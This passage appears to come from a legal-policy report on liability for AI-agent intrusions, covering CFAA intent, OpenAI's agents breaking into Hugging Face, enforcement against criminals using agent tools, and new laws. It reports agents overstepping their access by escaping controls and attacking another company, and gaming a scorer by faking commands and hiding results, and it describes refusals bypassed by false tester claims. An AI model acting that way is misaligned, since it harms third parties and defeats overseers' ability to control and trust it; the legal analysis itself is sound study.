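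### What the CFAA requires the government to prove

The CFAA requires intentional access. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, proving this at trial takes evidence that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised when it took place. Even if a court treated the agents' logins as OpenAI's own access, a prosecutor would still need to show that somebody meant to enter Hugging Face's computers and knew they had no right to.

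The CFAA's damage offences, set out in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), don't fill the gap. One covers reckless damage and another requires no fault about the damage, but both require intentional access, so neither covers someone who recklessly runs a dangerous test. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had ruled on how intent works when an AI agent carries out the intrusion.

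The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied so fast that it crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. Someone who sends a program into other people's computers therefore can't use losing control of it as a defense. OpenAI had sent its agents only into practice targets, so the case against it lacks the intent to access that the government could prove against Morris.

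Section 2(b) of the federal code does not solve the problem either, because it applies only to someone who "willfully" caused the break-in. In some areas of law, according to Just Security, acting willfully even requires knowing that the act is illegal.

### Three lawyers, three answers

Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would leave a criminal indictment and a confession. Ohm is right about the conduct. Employees who had planned an attack on a message board, used other people's credentials and copied private code would be in serious trouble, and OpenAI might be too. But replacing the agents with employees also adds a person who knew what was happening and wanted it to happen, and the real case has no such person.

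Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. He also doubts that amending it would help much, because such laws are meant to apply to all technologies in the same way.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence of ignorance is available only once. The first company whose agents carried out an intrusion could say it had not known they were capable of it. After a second, third and fourth incident, he argues, nobody can say that, and the next intrusion is at least a knowing one.

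Kajunju's argument is strong on recklessness but weaker on intent, because a laboratory that knows some of its agents may escape still doesn't intend them to. A company has been warned only about incidents that it or others had discovered before it started the next test. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so that incident could not have warned anyone in July.

His argument would be strongest against a company that ran the same test again with the same model and the same open connection. Its staff would know that a break-in was close to certain, and a jury could infer that they intended it. The argument is weaker against OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July. The staff knew that agents had attacked an OpenAI system, but they believed they had closed the route, and they had not seen agents attack another company.

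It is less clear whether they were reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, argued in July that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained. OpenAI later revealed that staff had let the test continue on 27 June and found a serious compromise on 5 July. A prosecutor could now argue that they consciously took a substantial risk, but would have no suitable hacking offence to charge.

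British law has a similar gap. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause this kind of harm.

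### When is a company at fault?

A company has no mind of its own, so criminal law attributes a human's state of mind to it. In the United States, a company is responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit. English law is narrower and holds a company responsible when a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that both systems require a human with a guilty mind, and that an AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

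American prosecutors sometimes add together what different employees knew to prove that a company had the knowledge an offence requires. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. Different employees knew about different parts of the transactions or the rule. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. Other courts have been wary of the idea, particularly where the offence requires intent.

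Suppose a court combined what different OpenAI employees knew and attributed it to the company. One team knew in May that agents were getting online, other staff knew in June that agents were exploring the network, and by 5 July still others knew that agents had seized an internal service. The company would then have known a good deal about a danger, but combining its employees' knowledge can't create a decision to enter Hugging Face's computers.

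For some offences, prosecutors do not have to identify a guilty individual. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, provided senior management played a substantial part in the breach. If escaped agents had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, a prosecutor could ask how the laboratory ran its tests and who had approved them. The Act covers deaths, not the copying of private code, so it does not help Hugging Face.

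Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would turn Ohm's thought experiment into a rule. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls it and benefits from it. That would give Hugging Face a much clearer claim. For a crime that requires intent, a court would still have to decide whether an agent can have a guilty mind to attribute to the company.

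### Investigations up to December 2026

By 5 December 2026 no prosecutor had announced a criminal charge over these intrusions. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors can bring charges without a victim's consent, but they would be reluctant to call a victim who agrees with the defence as a witness.

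Politicians and state officials have been more active. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), who lead a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July about its safeguards. Fifteen state attorneys general then told the company to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 24 August Alabama announced an investigation under its consumer protection law (Reuters, 2026, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless", but he was using the word politically.

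California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of obstructing investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The obstruction claim concerns what people did after the attack, which nobody could blame on an agent. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction for hiding a hack from regulators, although he had not taken part in the hack. OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face within a day of the alarm that led OpenAI to the connection, and it has published far more than Uber did.

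States can open criminal investigations into AI companies. *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation* (Burg, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general announced one into OpenAI in April over a deadly shooting at Florida State University. No state has publicly opened one over the hacks.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thinks this is fair only if that person can predict and control the machine's behavior. This is possible with an ordinary program, because a programmer wrote its rules. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience and may keep changing them once in use, so its makers can't fully predict what it will do and its operators can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must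 either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover everything they do.

Criminal lawyers use the narrower term "hard AI crime" for these cases. Abbott and Sarch apply it to harm that would be criminal if a person had caused it but that cannot be traced to any person's criminal fault. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor take up the idea in *Hard AI Crime* (2024). If a trading program taught itself to manipulate a market, and its owners neither wanted nor expected this, nobody would have the guilty mind that the offence requires.

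Version C fits this description, and so do Anthropic's incidents, at least on present evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion fits only in part. No one could have predicted what a particular agent would do on a particular day, but people controlled whether the experiment ran. They decided to switch off the safeguards, to include exercises that might be impossible, to let the test continue in June and to resume it in July. Matthias's argument is most persuasive about the individual act, whereas lawyers often look for fault in an earlier decision. For example, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but he is still to blame if he knew he was exhausted and kept driving.

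### Punishing the AI itself

If no person is guilty, the remaining possibility is that the AI system is. Under Hallevy's third model, a court would convict an AI system that committed the forbidden act with the required mental state, which he defines in terms of processing information and pursuing a goal. He also adapts the punishments, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with a period out of use.

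Abbott and Sarch make the best case for punishing the AI system itself before rejecting it. The argument is that destroying a valuable system would hurt its owners, who would then take more care, and that the state could use a conviction to show victims that it condemns what happened to them. They compare this with punishing companies, which have no feelings either. But a fine on a company affects people who can change how it behaves, and a state can put pressure on an AI system's owners by fining them directly. Abbott and Sarch also worry that giving machines a legal status might lead to giving them rights.

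OpenAI has already imposed something like Hallevy's harshest sentences. To prevent further harm, it stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and has since locked it in encrypted storage. Nobody thought a trial was necessary, and it is unclear whom a court would have tried. The agent that handed out assignments was one of many running on the same model, and most of the others never joined the message board, so deleting the model would punish them all for what a small minority did.

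Nerantzi and Sartor base their argument on deterrence. An agent that maximises a reward does not need to understand blame. If its designers make legal penalties reduce that reward, it may avoid crimes that would leave it with less reward overall. The Hugging Face records allow a rough test of this, because the agents expected to fail if the scorer caught them cheating. They held back flags they had already calculated and warned newcomers not to look at them. But they also spent days trying to deceive the scorer, and at least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain commands that agents had faked. Like some human offenders, the agents responded to the threat of a penalty by trying not to get caught, so deterrence would work only if they could not tamper with the evidence.

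### Is the gap as large as it looks?

Several philosophers think that Matthias exaggerated the gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into smaller ones. For example, it may be possible to make an official explain what happened even if nobody can be blamed. OpenAI's report is an incomplete explanation of that kind, and California's subpoena is an attempt to get a fuller one.

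In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people who suffer serious harm want somebody to punish, and that they may pick the wrong person if no one deserves punishment. The replies above can miss this risk. The staff member on call on 27 June would be an obvious scapegoat. That person gave bad advice, but had not designed the test and may have known nothing about the events of May.

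A gap in criminal liability isn't always a defect. Most accidents are not crimes, and a legal system that convicted somebody for every serious harm would convict some people who had done nothing wrong. In version C, convicting nobody seems right, because the manager gave a sensible instruction and had no warning. That outcome is harder to accept when a company has a great deal of expertise and has had several warnings.

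Abbott and Sarch propose modest changes for the harder cases, including new negligence offences for people who carelessly design, test or operate AI systems, and a named person responsible for each system. A negligence offence would suit the Hugging Face case much better than the CFAA does, because the prosecutor would not need to attribute 17,000 events to anyone. The trial would be about identifiable decisions, such as resuming the test on 7 July, and whether a careful laboratory would have made them.

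The main argument against such an offence is that companies might reveal less. Almost everything the public knows about these intrusions comes from reports the laboratories chose to publish and records they chose to share. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware while drafting that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. If prosecutors used a report as a confession, as Ohm's comparison suggests they could, company lawyers would advise against writing the next one. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring companies to report incidents, or by giving lighter penalties to those that come forward early.

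## How are people who misuse agents caught, and where does enforcement fail?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own agents' break-ins. A sales manager who orders a break-in has good reason to keep quiet, so someone else has to notice it, trace it to him and persuade the police to investigate. The manager in version A would be fairly easy to catch. His agent connects to the rival's server from his employer's network, the provider probably has his work email address, and his computer may hold a log of every command. A criminal who expects an investigation can avoid leaving most of this evidence.

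### Noticing the break-in

Police can't investigate an intrusion they never hear about. On 26 October 2026, Seoul police announced that they had arrested seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, private schools, golf courses and a funeral company that lost 1.22 million records. Only 15 of the organisations had reported any harm by then, according to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). Some of the others probably hadn't noticed, since copying data leaves the original in place. But *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the group had demanded money from 38 victims. At least 23 of those apparently received a demand and didn't report the attack.

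The model's provider often sees more than the victim does, because the user's instructions and the agent's commands pass through its computers. But criminals give agents much the same instructions as security testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. The amateur who breached 14 companies got past refusals by claiming to be a security tester.

Companies can also miss misuse that is spread across several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse seldom stays on one platform and that attackers may use different models at different stages. If one company's model lists a server's weaknesses and another's writes the attack, neither company sees the whole plan.

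### Bans and referrals

A provider that spots misuse usually closes the account. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, or nearly 4,000 a day. The campaign site No AI Lockout cites a later Anthropic count of 1.45 million bans but doesn't make clear which months it covers. Users filed 52,000 appeals in that period and won 1,700, or about 3%.

These totals don't include the reasons for the bans, so an outsider can't tell how many of the banned users were criminals. A ban is also a light penalty for a hacker, who can open another account or move to another provider.

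Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, the suspects were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted the authorities, other companies and the victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia and used a chatbot for part of the conversation. OpenAI banned their accounts. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers also reported disabling accounts and projects linked to attackers.

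These cases show what the company did, but not whether the police opened an investigation. The company may not know either, because police seldom tell an informant what became of a tip, and an arrest can take years. A provider could still publish how many cases it refers. Anthropic already does this for child sexual abuse material, and reported 613 items to the American clearing house in the first half of 2025. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it. They have no similar duty for hacking, so Anthropic, which promises to share intelligence "where appropriate", can decide when to do so.

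### The attacker who broke into more than 100 companies

In September 2026 the security firm Gambit reported on criminals who had run several AI hacking tools from one server. One of the tools was Cairn, a freely available program for directing teams of agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at another firm, NorForge, then looked for more Cairn users with search engines that list internet-connected machines. His report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), describes more than 20 control panels that anyone could open and that probably belonged to criminals. He linked 14 of them to a single Chinese-language operation with over 1,100 attack projects.

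A Cairn user supplies a starting point, such as a shop's web address, and a goal. The agents post what they have discovered and what they plan to try next on a shared board. Hints from the user are optional. In one project against a large American online retailer, the agents met their goal by hiding a script on the retailer's site that let an attacker send commands to the site.

Fagerland did not name the victims, but Reuters identified them from the panels. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins, according to the Reuters report *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026). The hacker started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. The agents appeared to be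 using Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Fagerland put the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.

A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. At that rate, a hundred would take about 2,300 hours, or 96 days of nonstop work, not counting failed attempts. The hacker did it all in three weeks by running agents in parallel.

The extent of the harm is less clear. Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the site held only product support pages. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

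Neither the investigation nor the Reuters report names a suspect, and no charge has become public. The panels exposed the victims, the methods and even the login for the server where the attacker stored stolen data, but not the attacker's name. NorForge isn't certain how many people were involved and calls the operation a "cluster". Legally, the case is version A on a much larger scale, and intent would be easy to prove if the police found the hacker. One task began with a list of shopping sites where a program had already checked that customers could place orders, and the operation seemed aimed at lasting access to the sites' payment systems.

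The investigation also shows why a provider can't ban everyone who attacks a website. Fagerland found many panels that seemed to belong to honest security testers. He had to read the targets and instructions to distinguish them from malicious users, and even then he stated his conclusions as likelihoods.

### From an account to a person

Finding the account behind an attack doesn't always identify the attacker. A business that builds on a model gets an API key, a code that lets its software use the model, and is billed for any use of that key. Anthropic points out that criminals who steal these keys get free computing power and make their attacks appear to come from the keys' owners. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that the attacks blended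 in with the owners' normal traffic.

If the sales manager had done this with a key stolen from a bakery chain, the provider would have closed the chain's account, and the police might have contacted the chain first. Only the chain's records could then have shown that none of its staff had sent the instructions.

Investigators also used to take a skilled attack as a sign of a trained team, often one that worked for a government. Anthropic no longer regards skill as a reliable sign of who is responsible, because an activist, various criminals and a state spy all ran campaigns that would have needed many experts a year earlier.

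Attackers who are discovered have often been careless. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server and the access codes for several of his messaging bots. The Cairn users left their panels open, and the amateur left his session logs on a server he had broken into. Published cases probably make criminals who use agents look clumsier than they are, because careful ones are less likely to appear in them.

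In one of the three scenarios in Krook's paper, nobody knows who the user is or what the user intended. These two problems can be separated. In version A, the instruction names the crime, so a prosecutor who has the log only has to identify the user. Version B is much harder to prosecute because "I don't care how" means little by itself. The police can't look for evidence of what the user meant, such as a week of failed searches or a remark to a colleague, until they know who the user is.

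People whom an agent hires may be unable to help the police identify who was using it. The freelancer who logged in to the rival's server dealt only with the agent, and could give the police little more than an account name and a payment record. Krook notes that RentAHuman, the website where agents advertise jobs, relies on cryptocurrencies and is opaque about how it operates, so the payment might not help the police much either.

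### Preserving the evidence

Once the police know which provider to ask, they need to keep the records from being deleted. Anthropic says a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks legal authority to see the data. The request alone doesn't oblige the company to disclose anything, and the police would normally need a warrant to read the manager's instructions. The procedure is quick, but it can't recover records the provider has already deleted, and it doesn't help if the police ask the wrong company.

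When a user connects Claude Code to another company's model, the instructions go to whoever runs that model, and Anthropic may have no copy. In the autumn of 2026, somebody broke into several South Korean banks, and the American security firm CrowdStrike found traces of Claude Code. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker had used it with models from three other companies: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

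If the manager runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company can ban him or tip off the police, and the only record of his requests may be on a machine he can wipe. He can also alter the model so that it never refuses, which removes the evidence that refusals can produce. The amateur's repeated false claims of permission showed what he knew, but a user has no reason to make such claims to a model that never refuses.

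That loss is serious, but it mostly returns the police to where they were before AI agents existed. The victim's server still logs the connection, the attacker may still have rented a machine from a hosting company, and anyone who demands a ransom has to contact the victim and collect the money. These traces can lead to a person and prove the break-in. They are much weaker evidence of what that person told the agent to do, so open-weight models give the most protection to someone in version B. A prosecutor might prove that the manager's agent entered the rival's server but be unable to show whether the manager asked for a break-in or for a list from public sources.

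### Across borders

The bank attacks also show the problem of jurisdiction. They exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, and the authorities traced 33 internet addresses (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). An internet address identifies a machine, which the attacker may have rented or hijacked. CrowdStrike believes the attacker speaks Chinese (The Korea Times, 2026, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*), but Chinese speakers live in many countries. A week after the attacks came to light, the police were still trying to establish whether they were looking for one person or a group.

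Countries generally claim the power to punish attacks on computers in their territory wherever the attacker is, so they rarely lack the legal right to prosecute. Arresting the attacker is harder. For example, China doesn't extradite its own citizens and has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Anthropic ran into this limit with a group in the Chinese city of Changsha. Its investigators identified two members as computing undergraduates and learned that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job at another. The group had its agents search around the clock for weaknesses in foreign governments' systems. Anthropic banned the accounts and increased its monitoring, and its account of the case reports no further action. Chinese police would have had their own reason to act, because the break-ins that the students carried out by hand all targeted victims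 in China.

A foreign government is even less likely to help when the hackers work for it. Anthropic links another operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation's targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Prosecutors sometimes indict such hackers anyway. An indictment names them publicly and makes travel risky for them, but a trial is unlikely.

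### Who has been prosecuted?

The Seoul arrests are the clearest criminal case so far against someone who used an AI agent to attack other people's computers. They were South Korea's first arrests of a suspect who had used generative AI for large-scale hacking, according to *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026). Police accuse a 32-year-old man of leading the group. He began in September 2025 with ordinary programs that scan websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he added an AI coding agent and Artex, a Chinese system that carries out test intrusions by itself. Artex also appeared in the bank attacks.

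Of the roughly 90 organisations on the police's list, he broke into 60 during his 44 days with the new tools and about 30 in the year before that. The agents may not account for all of the increase in speed, because he had a year's practice by then. He had no formal training in computing, but he had spent three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company.

Police sent his case to prosecutors on 23 October while he was in detention. 何 lists the expected charges as extortion, attempted extortion and offences under South Korea's law on information networks. None of these offences depends on the use of AI, so prosecutors can treat him as a hacker with a better tool. That fits Coco's view that people who commit crimes with AI are direct perpetrators. But the trial may not test that view, because about a third of the break-ins took place before he had an agent, and the extortion charges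 concern what the group demanded from its victims. A court could convict him without deciding who carried out the other 60 break-ins.

Many other cases that the press describes as AI crime involve no agent. In November 2026 American prosecutors obtained an indictment against three people accused of using AI to impersonate company executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. The three often approached the companies' accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). In the alleged scheme, AI helped them pose as other people, but they deceived the accountants themselves. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help create ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The chatbots helped write the program but did not choose a target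 or use it. Neither case raises the questions about causation and foresight that arise when an agent chooses the steps.

There are very few known prosecutions of people for what their agents did, and no reported conviction that depended on an agent's own choices. This doesn't mean the law can't reach such people. Agents that can carry out a whole intrusion are new, and hacking cases often take years to reach a verdict. Prosecutors also don't need to mention an agent when they only have to prove that the defendant gained access to a computer, so some cases involving agents may already have gone through the courts uncounted. The attackers in the bank and Cairn cases are free because nobody has publicly identified them, and no court has been able to decide whether an agent's break-in counts as theirs.

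Because there are few cases, the harder legal arguments remain untested. Prosecutors start with defendants whose intentions are plain, like the man in Seoul. A user who gave a vague order would be riskier to charge, and until someone charges one, lawyers can only guess how a jury would react to an instruction like "I don't care how".

### What Executive Order 14409 changes

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to enter or damage a computer illegally, or who use it during an illegal entry to further some other crime. The order gives the example of someone who uses AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that then serves a criminal or unlawful purpose. The instruction is a single paragraph, Section 4, and most of the order concerns the defence of government systems and voluntary testing of new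 models.

Section 4 of the order lists three existing statutes, which cover identity fraud, hacking (the CFAA) and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), and adds "all other applicable Federal criminal laws". Only Congress can create a federal crime, so the order doesn't change the definition of any offence. The manager in version A was already committing a crime on 1 June. In version B the prosecutor must still prove that he intended the access, and in version C he is still innocent.

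The priority is also narrower than the list of statutes suggests, because both groups must be connected to illegal access or damage to a computer. A fraudster whose agent tricks pensioners out of their savings without hacking anything falls outside it. Prosecutors can still charge him with wire fraud, but section 4 doesn't give his case priority.

The order could help at the earlier stages. A prosecutor who knows that superiors want such cases may send the preservation request sooner, or press a foreign police force harder for help. But section 4 sets no target and provides no money or staff, and section 5 makes the order subject to available funds. Victims also cannot go to court to demand a prosecution, because the order gives no one enforceable rights. The order is meant to address a lack of attention to these cases, but the problem in the Cairn case was that investigators did not know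 who the suspect was.

### Tying each agent to a person

One response to anonymous users is to link every agent to a person's identity. The AI AGENT Act would require providers to identify each agent's human operator in this way, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released the bill as a discussion draft in June 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing it.

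The draft AI AGENT Act would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million users a month. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* lists the provider's other duties: the agent must follow the user's directions, get the user's express consent before passing on its authority, and record its actions as it goes. The FTC could remove providers that break the rules from the register, though catching criminals isn't the draft's main purpose.

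That record would be valuable to an honest user in a dispute. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept, could have used it to show exactly what the agent did. The police would find it less dependable, because the user is allowed to tell the agent to delete its records. That rule makes sense for privacy, but it also lets a guilty user erase the evidence.

The draft would do little about hacking. The manager's agent breaks into a private company's server, which isn't a large online platform and never agreed to receive agents. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home would have no provider to register, and a criminal who intends to break the CFAA won't be deterred by registration rules. Linking agents to people would be more useful against fraud on shopping sites and social media, where a platform could turn away any agent without a verified person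 behind it.

Identity verification can fail. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had automated account creation, including the identity checks. It also sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. When a victim completed the genuine check, the group took over the verified session. An agent registered this way would carry an innocent person's name. The police might then suspect that person more strongly than they would suspect the owner of a stolen key, because the system had supposedly confirmed who it was.

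Identity checks would mostly intrude on the privacy of honest users. Anthropic already checks the identity of some users whose accounts it has flagged. TechCrunch (2026) reports that it may collect a selfie and a map of the person's face, which some states protect by law as biometric data. The company says this affects only a small subset of users and is part of its appeals process. A general rule would extend similar checks to everyone who uses an agent, even for tasks such as booking a holiday. A leak of these records could do lasting harm because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

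Linking an agent to its user's identity also reveals more than linking a single purchase to it, because the same agent may handle the user's banking, reading and political posts. Anthropic's misuse report describes surveillance systems designed to identify and monitor dissidents. A register of agents and their owners would be very useful to a government with that aim.

A less intrusive design would work like a car's number plate. The website would see only a number, the provider would keep the name, and the police would need a court order to connect them. This would hide users' identities from the websites they visit while still giving investigators a lead. It would rely heavily on the provider to keep the names safe and refuse improper requests. It also would not cover someone running a modified open-weight model on a private machine, who could send out an agent with no number or with someone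 else's.

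## What can civil claims and new laws add?

A number plate for agents would not help the rival in version C, because the manager whose agent logged in with the leaked password committed no crime. The rival still lost control of its customer list and paid someone to find out how, and it might recover that money through a civil claim. It would not need the police, would have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and for some claims would not have to show that anyone wanted a break-in.

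### Suing the person who sent the agent

The obvious claim is negligence. The rival must show that the manager owed it a duty of care, that he took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. In version B the lack of care is fairly easy to show, because a reasonable person wouldn't tell software with internet access that he doesn't mind how it gets a competitor's data. In version C the manager named lawful sources, so the rival would have to show a lack of care in something else, such as a decision to skip all approvals.

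The rival might do better suing the head of IT's employer, because a civil court can make the company pay if he was careless in buying a badly behaved agent. Published warnings would help to prove the carelessness. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warned in July that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. A company that deployed agents after such warnings would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

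The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Courts readily compensate people for injury and property damage, but in negligence claims they seldom compensate purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover those losses. The rival's losses look similar, since copying a list damages no property. If the agent had wiped the server, the rival could argue that its property had been damaged, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

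Trade secrets law fits a stolen customer list better. Under the US federal statute, a person is liable for using a secret if he knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. Suppose the manager in version C receives a file full of private telephone numbers that no public source would contain, asks no questions and starts calling. He has reason to know, even if a criminal jury would doubt that he actually knew. He would argue that the company had not kept its list secret, because its password was available online.

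### Nobody to be vicariously liable for

Under vicarious liability, an employer must also pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an auditor put the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a private vendetta. The sales manager was trying to win customers for his employer, so the company would probably have to pay for any civil wrong he committed.

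The result is different if only the agent acted wrongly. Suppose the trainee, asked for a list from public sources, had found the leaked password and used it on her own initiative. The rival could sue the employer without showing that any manager was careless, because the trainee herself did wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a civil wrong, so the employer has nothing to be vicariously liable for. A company that replaces trainees with agents would therefore face fewer claims for the same mistakes. Ayres and Balkin object that nobody should owe less care because they used AI in place of a person. Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's algorithm as its employee would also close this gap.

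A claimant can also benefit from the agent's lack of legal personality, because the defendant cannot blame the software. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets because an Air Canada chatbot told him he could claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

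Most harm from agents will probably be on that scale. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that OpenAI's early agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The firm lists liability for such mistakes among the open questions about Warner's AI AGENT Act. No prosecutor would take up either case, and the provider's terms may exclude liability. Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, addresses unconscionable limits on liability and has separate rules for developers and deployers of AI systems.

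### What AB 316 takes away

California has added the principle of the Air Canada case to its Civil Code. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The wording covers the manager, his employer, the provider and the model developer. They can't blame the agent, but they can still blame one another and dispute causation and foreseeability. The rival must still prove every part of its claim. In version C, the manager could not argue that he isn't responsible because the agent did it, but he could argue that he took reasonable care and that nobody in his position would have expected what happened. A judge might have trouble separating the two arguments, since an agent's independence is often why nobody expected what it did. The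 Act applies only where there is a plaintiff, so prosecutors can't use it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, has relied on the Act in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, dated 29 September, alleges that OpenAI broke the California hacking statute that the Ninth Circuit interpreted in the Amazon case. That court held that the shopper, as the user, accessed Amazon. OpenAI was the user of its own agents, so the reasoning helps LASST, although state courts don't have to follow it.

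The statute, however, covers only someone who acts "knowingly", and AB 316 doesn't remove that requirement. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes notes in which the agents called the attack unethical. Those notes prove OpenAI's knowledge only if a court attributes the agents' thoughts to the company. AB 316 stops OpenAI from using the agents as an excuse, but it doesn't require a court to make that attribution.

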